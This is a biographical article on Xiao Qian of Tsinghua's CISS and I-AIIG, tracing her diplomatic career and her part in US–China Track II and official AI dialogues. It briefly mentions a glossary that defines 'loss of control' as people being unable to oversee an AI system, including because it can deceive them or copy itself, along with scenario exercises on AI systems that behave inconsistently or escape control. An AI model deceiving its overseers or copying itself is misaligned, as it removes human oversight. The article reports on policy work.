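# Xiao Qian: career and work in AI governance

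## Who is Xiao Qian, and what did she do before Tsinghua?

Xiao Qian (肖茜) is a Chinese specialist in international security and a former diplomat. She is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a foreign-policy think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and vice dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which studies how countries might agree on rules for artificial intelligence. She takes part in unofficial talks on AI between Chinese and American experts, and she writes about AI and US–China relations in Chinese and English.

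Readers outside China are most likely to come across Xiao's name on an article. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, proposed subjects for the AI talks that the Chinese and US governments were then preparing. The American magazine *Foreign Policy* first published the essay, in English, on 31 August 2026. Her author page on the commentary website China-US Focus, *Xiao Qian*, lists eight articles between February 2024 and May 2026, seven of them about AI. She also appears at meetings abroad. In March 2025 she went to Geneva for a symposium on AI safety and ethics organised by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (CISS, *XIAO Qian Attends Academic Exchange on Artificial Intelligence in Geneva*, 2025). The speakers' book for a 2023 gathering lists her alongside the former US Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and the basketball player Yao Ming (*U.S.-China People's Dialogue*, 2024).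 It is from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit that runs exchanges between the two countries.

She is not the Xiao Qian (肖千) who was China's ambassador to Australia for more than four years. 中国侨网's *中国驻澳大利亚大使馆举办肖千大使离任招待会* (2026) covers the ambassador's farewell reception in July 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors* (2026) lists the ambassador's successor, Liu Jinsong. She is also not Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese internet censorship at the University of California, Berkeley.

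Almost all the detail about her earlier career comes from one official biography, which circulates in several versions. I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian* and CISS's *Xiao Qian* (2020) have the longer text. CISS's *XIAO Qian* and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' participants' book, *2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue* (2025), have a shorter one. The versions share whole sentences, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

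None of them names a university or a degree. The 2025 participants' book lists her as "Dr.", but her own entry calls her "Ms. Xiao" and mentions no doctorate, while the entries for her Tsinghua colleagues Da Wei and Xue Lan mention theirs. Her education is therefore unclear.

### The Foreign Ministry, 2003 to 2014

From 2003 to 2014 Xiao served in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and in the Chinese embassies in Russia and the United Kingdom. She was third, second and first secretary, in that order according to CISS.

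These are the lower and middle ranks of an embassy. Only an attaché ranks below a third secretary, while the counsellor, minister-counsellor, minister and ambassador rank above a first secretary. Secretaries do much of the daily work, such as following an area of policy in the host country and reporting on it to the capital, keeping up contacts in ministries and parliament, and looking after visiting delegations.

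The career of Liu Xiaoming, later ambassador in London, gives an idea of how senior a first secretary is in the Chinese diplomatic service. According to a profile by Concordia, an American non-profit that holds public policy conferences, Liu was second secretary in Washington from 1989 to 1990 and first secretary from 1990 to 1993. He then became director of a division in the ministry department that covers North America. If his path is any guide, Xiao left the service as an experienced officer, at about the level where people start to run units but still some way below those who set policy. Liu's promotions came a generation earlier, so the comparison is rough.

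The biographies do not give the dates of her postings or the rank she held in each capital. They list Russia before the United Kingdom, but she may not have served in that order. They also leave out what she worked on, and their account of her eleven years as a diplomat mentions neither the United States nor technology. As far as the biographies show, the American side of her career begins with her next two jobs.

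### The National People's Congress, from 2015

In 2015 Xiao joined the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. The committee is one of the specialised committees that prepare business for the full congress, which meets once a year, and for its Standing Committee, which legislates between sessions. It examines treaties before the legislature votes on ratifying them, deals with foreign parliaments, and sometimes issues statements when a foreign legislature passes a measure that the Chinese government opposes.

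The NPC seldom, if ever, votes down what the Communist Party leadership puts before it, so the committee does not check the government as a US Senate committee can. It is more useful in foreign policy as a channel for contact. Members of the US Congress have a large say over sanctions, export controls and arms sales to Taiwan, and the committee gives them a Chinese counterpart who is not a Foreign Ministry official.

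A speech from the year Xiao arrived gives some idea of that work. The committee's chairwoman, Fu Ying, gave it on 4 June at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research academy in the field, at the release of the academy's annual report on the United States (Fu 2015). She began by describing a trip to the United States in mid-May, when she met American lawmakers and professors, visited seven think tanks and talked to journalists. Trips like this need staff to arrange the meetings, brief the delegation and write up what its hosts said. It is not known whether Xiao went on this one.

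The biographies say that Xiao "joined" the committee and "contributed to parliamentary engagement and work related to the NPC Spokesperson's Office", but they give no title or rank for her post. She was almost certainly on the staff rather than a member, because the committee's members are deputies of the congress and none of the biographies calls her a deputy.

The Spokesperson's Office serves the official who speaks for the annual session. On the eve of the session, the spokesperson gives a televised press conference to Chinese and foreign reporters, who ask about defence spending, territorial disputes and relations with Washington as well as legislation. Most of the work is therefore done beforehand, predicting the questions and agreeing on answers with the relevant ministries. The biographies say only that Xiao's work was "related to" the office, but it is reasonable to guess that a former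 first secretary who had served in London was useful in preparing for the foreign questions.

### The National Institute for Global Strategy

During these years Xiao also worked at a think tank, the National Institute for Global Strategy (NIGS), which she helped set up and then run from 2015 onwards, according to I-AIIG. NIGS is part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and works on China's foreign relations. It shares staff with the rest of the academy. For example, Zhao Hai, its director of international political studies, is also a senior fellow at the academy's Institute of World Economics and Politics, according to his entry in a 2025 book from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

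Think tanks of this kind write largely for officials. Da Wei, the director of CISS, who spent most of his career at a comparable institute, has written hundreds of policy papers for the Chinese government and dozens of academic articles, according to the 2023 speakers' book from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. These think tanks also host foreign experts for meetings. Xiao worked on this second activity, organising events, according to the biography, which lists no research or publications by her from this period.

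The biography names four of these events: the U.S.-China Manor Forum, the Joint U.S.-China Think Tank Project, the U.S.-China High-level Experts Dialogue and the Weekend Forum on Security and Strategy. For three of them it gives only the names, with no dates, partner institutions or topics. The titles of the Manor Forum and the Experts Dialogue show that they brought Chinese and American participants together, but it is unclear from the biography what the participants discussed or whether either event produced a document.

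The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted the launch of the Joint Think Tank Project's results on 6 July 2017. According to CSIS's *Joint U.S.-China Think Tank Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2017), American and Chinese experts spent about a year writing parallel reports on military relations, the Asia-Pacific region, economic relations, global governance and domestic politics. The American side published its text with the subtitle *An American Perspective*, and the Chinese side published its own as *China-U.S. Relations: Exploring a New Pathway to a Win-Win Partnership*.

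Parallel reports make sense for two groups that expect to disagree. A joint report tends to include only what both sides can accept. When two reports share an outline, a reader can compare them chapter by chapter and see where they differ. CSIS says the American papers found areas of common understanding and substantial differences between the two governments on issues including North Korea, the South China Sea and trade. The papers also proposed ways to manage those differences.

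Four people oversaw the American side: John Hamre, the head of CSIS and a former deputy secretary of defense; Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state; Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser; and J. Stapleton Roy, a career diplomat and former ambassador to China. Fu Ying led the Chinese side as principal expert of NIGS. According to a Tsinghua University profile, she held senior posts at the NPC committee, NIGS and CISS, the same three institutions as Xiao.

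CSIS does not mention Xiao in its announcement, but such announcements rarely include organisers. The only source for her part in the project is her biography, which does not describe what she did. Organising the project would have meant finding authors for each subject on both sides, keeping two sets of drafts to one timetable and bringing more than a dozen prominent people together in Washington.

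### Track I and Track II

In diplomacy, Track I dialogue means official talks between governments, while Track II dialogue means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other experts, who may pass the results on to their governments.

An official at a Track I meeting speaks for the state, so she keeps to her instructions, and anything she concedes is a concession by her government. A participant in Track II cannot commit anyone to anything, so she can suggest an idea, hear why the other side would reject it and improve it, while both governments remain able to disown the conversation. But nothing the participants agree on takes effect unless somebody in power acts on it.

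People who speak in an unofficial capacity can still be close to government. Fu Ying was chairing a committee of China's legislature in July 2017 when she led the Chinese half of the Joint Think Tank Project under her NIGS title. The Americans had left office, but they knew the people who had replaced them. Organisers want participants with such ties because a report is of little use to either side if no minister will talk to the people who wrote it. These ties also mean that a listener cannot always tell whether a Chinese participant is offering a personal opinion or testing one for the government.

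Another advantage of Track II is that it can continue when administrations change. The year-long project that ended in July 2017 must have begun around the middle of 2016, under President Obama, and it continued through an election and into a new administration.

The same thing has happened more recently with AI. Xiao points out that the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after May 2024. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental (Track I) dialogue. Meanwhile, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by CISS's count.

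Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this reaches governments. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on American and Chinese experts who want both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. The article says their dialogue's work "helps inform official discussions". That is plausible, and participants in such talks usually say the same, but the relevant memos and private briefings seldom become public, so readers mostly have to take the claim on trust.

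Xiao's years at NIGS, then, gave her practice in convening Americans and Chinese outside official channels before she worked on AI. The shorter version of her biography omits NIGS and goes straight from the legislature to Tsinghua. No version includes when she left the legislature or NIGS, or whether she held both posts at once or worked at NIGS on loan from the committee. All versions give January 2019 as the date she joined Tsinghua.

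## What are her posts at Tsinghua, and how is she tied to Fu Ying and Xue Lan?

Xiao arrived at Tsinghua in January 2019, when CISS was two months old. She has posts at CISS and I-AIIG, and now also heads the university's Office of International Affairs, which manages Tsinghua's foreign partnerships. Fu Ying, who founded CISS, is a former chair of the NPC committee where Xiao had worked. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, heads I-AIIG.

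### CISS

Tsinghua made Fu an adjunct professor and honorary dean of its Institute of International Relations in autumn 2018, according to a university notice dated 31 October. CISS opened a week later, on 7 November. In a message on the CISS website, Fu explained why she had proposed the centre. China had caught up with other countries in the number of its think tanks, she wrote, but not in their quality. She wrote that a good foreign affairs think tank should be "thirst-quenching", meaning that its work should be specific enough for officials to use. It should also explain China to foreigners, who in her view wanted information and often got a distorted picture, and its researchers should put themselves in the decision-maker's place.

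Fu said openly that she wanted the centre to serve the Party and the country, and CISS's current mission statement also puts China's foreign policy and national security first. Unlike most university centres in the United States or Britain, CISS does not stress its independence from government. This matters when reading what its staff publish abroad, because explaining Chinese policy to foreigners is one of its two objectives, along with advising policymakers.

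One administrator at CISS coordinates joint projects with national ministries and leading companies, and has helped run more than 30 projects, including one on AI. Her staff entry does not list the ministries or companies.

AI was already one of the centre's main research interests before Xiao joined. Fu's message listed it alongside global order, international security governance and national security. On 22 and 23 December 2018, the centre held a seminar outside Beijing on US–China relations for more than 40 scholars and company representatives. According to the first CISS bulletin, they discussed both countries' growing attention to high technology and Washington's steps to "decouple" the two countries in that field.

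Fu seems to have run the centre herself before Da Wei, a professor of international relations, became director. Her Tsinghua University profile gives her title there as chairman in English, but as 主任, the ordinary word for a director, in Chinese. It is not clear when Da took over.

### I-AIIG

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020, according to the institute's *Overview*. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs its academic committee. The institute studies the theory of global AI governance and what policymakers need from it, and aims to support China's part in international rule-making. Its partners include Cambridge University, Carnegie Mellon University and two UN bodies, the United Nations Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union.

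Its main public event is the annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The first took place on 18 December 2020, with the UN Development Programme as its international supporter. Tsinghua University (2020) lists keynote speakers from the UN, the International Telecommunication Union and the Chinese ministries for foreign affairs, science and technology, and industry. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, also spoke. The University of Melbourne hosted the forum in November 2025. Some of these contacts have lasted. Fabrizio Hochschild, who gave a keynote in 2020 as a UN under-secretary-general, visited I-AIIG in March 2026.

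In April 2026 the institute also began hosting a hub run with the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching body. The partners plan joint studies on monitoring AI risks and on ethical evaluation, a dual master's degree, and training for policymakers, with an emphasis on poorer countries, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026). Tsinghua University called it the UN university's first joint institution in mainland China. The launch announcement calls it only "one of the first", since Shanghai also has a hub for AI and finance.

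CISS and I-AIIG both work on AI, but CISS approaches it through security and diplomacy. In the autumn of 2026 the CISS website carried articles on weapons in space, Russia's parliamentary elections, Iran and trade friction with the European Union. I-AIIG works only on AI, often as a question of public administration. According to one paper on its website, citizens contact a government less often when it uses AI to answer them, and the drop is larger with systems that learn from data than with systems that follow fixed rules.

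Xue's work is closer to this second kind of research. In a speech to a Tsinghua conference, he compared today's language models to the engines of early cars (Xue, 2026, *Xue Lan on AI Governance*). Cars changed society only once there were roads, driving licences, traffic law, insurance and loans for buyers. He argued that AI likewise needs rules on who owns data and who is liable when a system fails, along with auditing, certification and public trust. A specialist in international security would more likely have started with military uses or the rivalry with Washington.

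### Xiao's work at the two institutes

According to her biographies, Xiao helped establish both institutes. CISS opened before she joined the university, so she may have worked on it while she was still at the legislature or NIGS, or the biographies may refer to later work building up its staff and programmes. The dates fit more easily for I-AIIG, which Tsinghua approved more than a year after she arrived.

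The date she became vice dean there is less certain. A biography on the CISS website, dated 28 April 2020, already gives her the title, though Tsinghua approved the institute only that month. Either she held the post from the beginning or someone later revised the text without changing the date.

Xiao is one of several deputy directors of CISS. The others on its leadership page are professors of international relations, but none of her biographies lists a professorship. The work they describe is mostly organising, as it was at NIGS.

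Xiao has had a part in both of CISS's flagship programmes. She started the CISS Youth Program, which trains young people for careers in policy. Her biography dated April 2020 appears among those of the executive committee of China Forum, the centre's programme for dialogue with foreigners. She also founded the Tsinghua Student Association of International and Strategic Studies, according to CISS. The biography gives no dates or membership figures for the youth programme or the association.

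She was one of the key organisers of I-AIIG's annual forum, though her biography does not specify the years. She also receives foreign visitors. On 26 February 2025 she hosted a delegation from the UK Youth Diplomatic Corps (I-AIIG, 2025), on what was largely a courtesy visit. She opened the meeting, described the institute, and presented China's approach to AI as one that encourages innovation while regulating for safety. The group also discussed China–UK relations and climate change. Such meetings were probably familiar to her from her time in the London embassy.

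The other vice dean on the I-AIIG leadership page is Liang Zheng, who coordinates the UN University hub with Jaimee Stuart of that university's institute in Macau. The hub's launch announcement does not mention Xiao. Liang also led a visit to a robotics company in April 2026. Judging from these few items, Liang seems to handle more of the research partnerships and industry contact, and Xiao more of the diplomacy, but I-AIIG has not published a division of duties.

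### The Office of International Affairs

Xiao's third post is university-wide. Her current biographies list her as dean of the Office of International Affairs, or dean of international affairs. The CISS leadership page uses "Director of the Office of International Cooperation and Exchange", apparently another translation of the same title.

Xiao was vice dean of international affairs before she became dean. Her biography dated April 2020 gives the earlier title, and Li Jinliang was dean for at least part of that time. None of the biographies gives the date she succeeded him. *Tsinghua University*, a member profile from the Association of Pacific Rim Universities (APRU), still lists Li Jinliang as dean and Li Luming as university president. Li Luming became president in December 2023, so if both names were correct at the same time, Xiao became dean after that.

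Reports on the British delegation in February 2025 and on her trip to Geneva that March mention her CISS or I-AIIG titles but not the international office. This is weak evidence that she was not yet dean, because such reports often include only the titles relevant to the event. She probably became dean between 2024 and 2026, perhaps after the spring of 2025.

The office gives her duties well beyond AI and security. In one week of March 2026, Tsinghua held an event for Latin American and Caribbean ambassadors, made the British economist Nicholas Stern an honorary professor, and arranged for its president to meet the chairmen of two American companies, Eli Lilly and Thermo Fisher. A university's international office usually prepares occasions like these, though Xiao's name does not appear in the notices.

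### Fu Ying

Fu joined the Foreign Ministry in 1978 and spent much of her career on Asia. According to CISS's *FU Ying*, she took part in the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992 and was later ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom. She then became a vice minister, responsible first for Europe and then for Asia, before moving to the legislature in 2013. Xiao has worked at many of the same institutions.

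| Institution | Fu Ying | Xiao Qian | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | 1978–2013; vice minister from 2009 | 2003–2014 | Documented by date (2003–2013), but in a very large organisation |
| London embassy | Ambassador, 2007–2009 | Posted there; years not given | Same institution only |
| NPC Foreign Affairs Committee | Chair from 2013 to 2017 or 2018; vice-chair from 2018 | Joined in 2015 | Documented by date |
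| NPC spokesperson's work | Spokesperson for the annual sessions of 2013–2017 | Work "related to" the office; years not given | Probable |
| NIGS | Chief expert and chair of the academic committee; in post by July 2017 | From 2015 | Documented through the Joint Think Tank Project |
| CISS | Founding chair, November 2018 | From January 2019 | Documented by date |
| I-AIIG | Honorary dean by December 2020 | Vice dean, possibly from April 2020 | Same institution; probably the same years |

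None of these sources states that Xiao worked directly for Fu, and the two women's biographies do not mention each other. Everything that follows about a working relationship is inference.

The case that Xiao worked directly with Fu is strongest for the years at the legislature. Fu gave the spokesperson's press conference at five annual sessions, the last in March 2017, and a different spokesperson took over in 2018. Xiao joined the committee in 2015, so she helped prepare Fu unless her work for the Spokesperson's Office began only with the 2018 session. At NIGS, the only documented link between them is the Joint Think Tank Project. As an organiser, Xiao would normally have dealt directly with Fu, who led her side, but she could have gone through someone else.

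Xiao probably reported to Fu at CISS for a time, if she was already deputy director while Fu ran the centre. Their connection in London is the least certain, because Fu was ambassador there for about two of Xiao's eleven years as a diplomat, and Xiao may have served in the embassy before or after her.

Fu probably had a role in bringing Xiao to Tsinghua, though nobody has documented it. Xiao arrived two months after Fu opened the centre, having already worked at two institutions where Fu held a senior post. This suggests that Fu knew Xiao's work and wanted her there, as senior officials like to bring along people they trust. Another possible explanation is that China has a limited number of people who have served in embassies, speak good English and can organise a meeting with Americans, and they tend to end up at the same few institutions. Both explanations could be true.

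### Xue Lan

Xue has spent his career in universities. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon and helped lead Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, eventually as dean. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, which runs an English-taught master's programme for students from China and abroad.

He also advises the government as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, which published eight principles for responsible AI in 2019. He is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Caixin's *Xue Lan* (2024). Counsellors can put proposals to the country's leaders but do not make policy. Abroad, he belongs to the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration and the leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed annual meeting on internet policy. According to the Forum's *Mr. Lan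 Xue*, he is also a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings, CISS's partner in its AI dialogue.

Xiao's tie to Xue is easier to establish than her tie to Fu, and probably more recent. Xue is the dean of I-AIIG, and Xiao works under him as one of his vice deans. Their biographies show no connection between them before she came to Tsinghua and don't mention anything they have written together.

Xue and Fu both spoke at the first I-AIIG forum in 2020, part of a series that Xiao helped organise. The participants' book for the 2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue has entries for both Xiao and Xue. Xue appears to have joined a May 2026 discussion on the risks of advanced AI without Xiao. The US senator Bernie Sanders convened it on Capitol Hill, and Xue's biographical note describes the discussion but does not mention her.

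## How did she move into AI governance, and what part does she play in US–China talks?

Xiao came to AI through security talks. Her biographies list no work on technology before Tsinghua, and her earliest documented contact with AI is a conference session in July 2019, six months after she arrived there. That October, she attended the first round of the Track II dialogue on AI held by CISS and the Brookings Institution. The earliest article on her China-US Focus page dates from February 2024, more than four years after that first round.

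### How the CISS–Brookings dialogue began

This account comes from Xiao's remarks at an online panel on 10 January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In July 2019, CISS held a special session on AI at the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference at Tsinghua, and invited experts from around the world. Afterwards, Brookings asked the centre's then chairperson, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The machine-made transcript is garbled at this point and doesn't include the chairperson's name, but the description fits Fu Ying.

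On this account the idea was American, and Fu agreed to it for the Chinese side. Two other speakers gave different starting points. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, traced the project to a conversation in the late 2010s with an unnamed "very senior leader" about the danger of an AI arms race. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue when he worked at Brookings, recalled the alarm after the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. He and his colleagues worried that each country would build up military AI because the other was doing so. They started with two countries because, as he saw it, nuclear norms had also begun between two powers and spread from there. The accounts are compatible, and Xiao has no part in the founding in any of them beyond having been present.

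Forrest's Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024) names the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, as a second funder. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under President Biden, leads the American team.

### Closed meetings, scenarios and glossaries

The teams meet in third countries, and they met online during the pandemic. They published nothing for the first few years. Meserole said this reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations did a lot to build trust. It helped that the participants had met in person before the pandemic.

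Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they will expect China to field unsafe systems quickly and be tempted to cut their own testing to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side understands the dangers removes one reason to rush, at least for readers who believe it.

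Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, wrote many of the scenarios. The first were simple hypotheticals, meant to get people away from their prepared positions. Later the organisers ran full games, with Americans and Chinese on the same team. The subjects included an accident with an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-made disinformation, and AI in a crisis that could turn nuclear. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and the differences showed her what each side feared most.

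The teams also discovered early that they were using the same words for different things, so each side wrote its own glossary. Brookings (2024) published the American one on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese experts have published theirs in two parts. The glossaries are separate documents, so a reader has to compare them to see where the two sides differ, although Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, calls the result a "shared glossary". The glossaries don't bind either government.

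The Americans define an "existential risk" as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Writers on AI risk usually keep the term for human extinction or something close to it, so a Chinese expert who assumed the usual meaning would badly misread the Americans. They define "loss of control" as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, including because it can deceive them or copy itself.

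Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said at the January 2025 event that the group cared less about agreeing on terms like "meaningful human control" than about learning why each side defines them as it does. This approach probably kept the work going when relations were bad, but it left the two sides without a shared definition of that term. In September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, another participant, was still asking for one. He warned that without it, both countries could use identical wording to justify different levels of machine autonomy, AsiaOne reports.

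### From weapons to "loss of control"

By January 2025 the teams had met 11 times, and the next round was due in February alongside the Munich Security Conference. Much of the earlier work was about weapons. Xiao said the subjects included target identification, compliance with international law, training data and system safety.

Recent rounds have dealt more with advanced AI in general. The 13th was held in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025 and had more than 30 participants. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), it centred on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, and the experts used specific cases to discuss how to manage the risks. They also ran two scenario exercises, one on threats from non-state actors and the other on AI systems that behave inconsistently.

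The 14th round, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, drew more than 40 people. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) lists the terminology of "loss of control", risk tiers and the misuse of AI by non-state actors as the main topics. Participants also discussed nuclear and biological security, and how to align AI systems with human intentions so that people do not lose control of them. Terrorists and AI systems that escape human control are easier for two rivals to discuss than their own arsenals, because both governments can see themselves as potential victims.

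CISS does not mention Xiao in its reports on these two rounds, though she may well have attended both. It names only Da Wei and Kahl, who both gave remarks, in the Dubai report and nobody in the Munich one.

### What Xiao said in January 2025

The fullest public account of her part in the dialogue comes from the Brookings event. The moderator, Ryan Hass of Brookings, introduced her as Tsinghua's dean of international affairs, so she had probably taken over that office by then, most likely in 2024.

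Xiao said the Chinese side had wanted a channel of communication and enough mutual understanding to avoid misreading the other country. She believed the dialogue had met those goals among the experts. But she said that tension between the two countries had limited its progress, and that each new set of sanctions made the meetings harder to hold.

She gave three reasons why the project had survived. Both teams thought the subject was too important to drop, and both thought the two countries could not risk a misunderstanding about it. In 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers had also published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of difficult discussions, which encouraged the teams to try something similar for AI. She said the Chinese side draws on roughly 20 to 30 experts, who do not all attend every round but hold their own meetings in between.

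Xiao argued that think tanks should prepare while governments were "not ... ready to discuss this very directly". Asked about an arms race, she said that countries easily slide into one when they put competition ahead of cooperation. She also corrected an impression Hass had raised earlier, that Chinese experts doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks) is coming soon. She said that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided on the question and that some strongly believed in AGI.

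The event also showed the limits of such a conversation in public. When a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compare, only Schneider answered. She said the United States had published its policies on military AI, but the Americans were still waiting for comparable statements from China.

### Her other dialogues

On 3 April 2025 CISS held another Track II meeting, this time online with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Xiao moderated the session on US–China cooperation and competition in AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). Scott Singer of Carnegie described how Americans were assessing DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and Dong Ting proposed three areas for cooperation. CISS reports that the participants agreed on the need for more coordination on safety standards,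 but does not record any of Xiao's own views.

A week earlier she had been in Geneva for the UN disarmament institute's symposium, where she spoke for herself on a panel about building knowledge and skills. According to CISS, she said that universities could build communities of experts on AI governance and train people from developing countries. On the same trip she visited the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, to discuss cooperation between China and Europe. She is also a member of the UN institute's Roundtable on AI Safety and Ethics, a multi-year project that began in 2024.

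### The official talks

Officials from the two governments first met specifically about AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks in November 2023. In November 2024 the two presidents met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks then paused until Trump and Xi's agreement of May 2026.

The new dialogue started within the trade talks. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026 and discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the governments had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

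Xi was in Washington that week on a state visit. At the end of it, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

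On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models and would have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

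Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were friendly but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the APEC summit that day, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026, *Summarizing Shenzhen*).

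### How much reaches the two governments

The dialogue's best claim to influence is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Kahl said that one point the teams had agreed on was keeping humans in control of launch decisions, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and traced the agreement to the glossary.

Kahl may have brought the idea to the Track II dialogue from government, even though the order of events suggests that it started in the dialogue. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, while he was at the Pentagon. The talks could still have helped by showing Americans that Chinese experts would accept the principle, or by getting Chinese officials used to the wording. That contribution would be real, but smaller than Forrest claimed.

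People in other Track II talks make similar claims. A participant in a separate meeting of American and Chinese experts in Thailand in May 2024 said that AI would probably not have been on the agenda for Biden and Xi's 2023 summit without Track II, because officials first had to get comfortable with a complicated subject (DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*). The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. The participant said that former officials also brief old colleagues "over a beer" and can only hope that the Chinese side does the same.

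The dialogue's ideas might reach Chinese officials through CISS. The centre does research commissioned by ministries, including the Foreign Ministry, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). AI is one of the formal responsibilities of that ministry's arms control department, which makes it an obvious office to receive the ideas. Washington has no single equivalent. None of this shows that a particular paper reached a particular official, or that Xiao delivered it.

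In September 2026, about two weeks before the governments announced their incident channel, Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings published proposals that grew out of the dialogue. Sisson proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

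The announced channel looks a little like Jiang's hotline, but the governments had been preparing their talks since May, and two weeks is very little time for a published paper to change a summit agreement. The experts could have passed on the idea privately much earlier, but outsiders can't check this. The official channel also came out of talks led by trade and finance officials, and neither government has described it as a military line. The September announcement doesn't include the proposed limits on nuclear and cyber weapons, which are more central to the CISS–Brookings work.

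A hotline might not work well. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has pointed out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly stressed the value of a "green light from the top in China" for official talks in October 2026 (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). If they are right, Track II talks can supply ideas and vocabulary in advance but cannot replace a decision by Xi.

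## What does she argue about AI risk and US–China cooperation?

Xiao has argued since 2024 that China and the United States will keep competing over AI but should still work together on the dangers they share. Over that time, her emphasis has changed on which dangers matter most and on how much trust the two governments need before they can begin cooperating.

### From weapons to frontier models

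A few weeks before the official talks of May 2024, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) described what unofficial talks could contribute. Xiao wrote it with Zhu Rongsheng, a non-resident fellow at CISS. They drew on the CISS–Brookings dialogue, which they say was started by Fu Ying and the retired US Marine general John Allen. The two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments.

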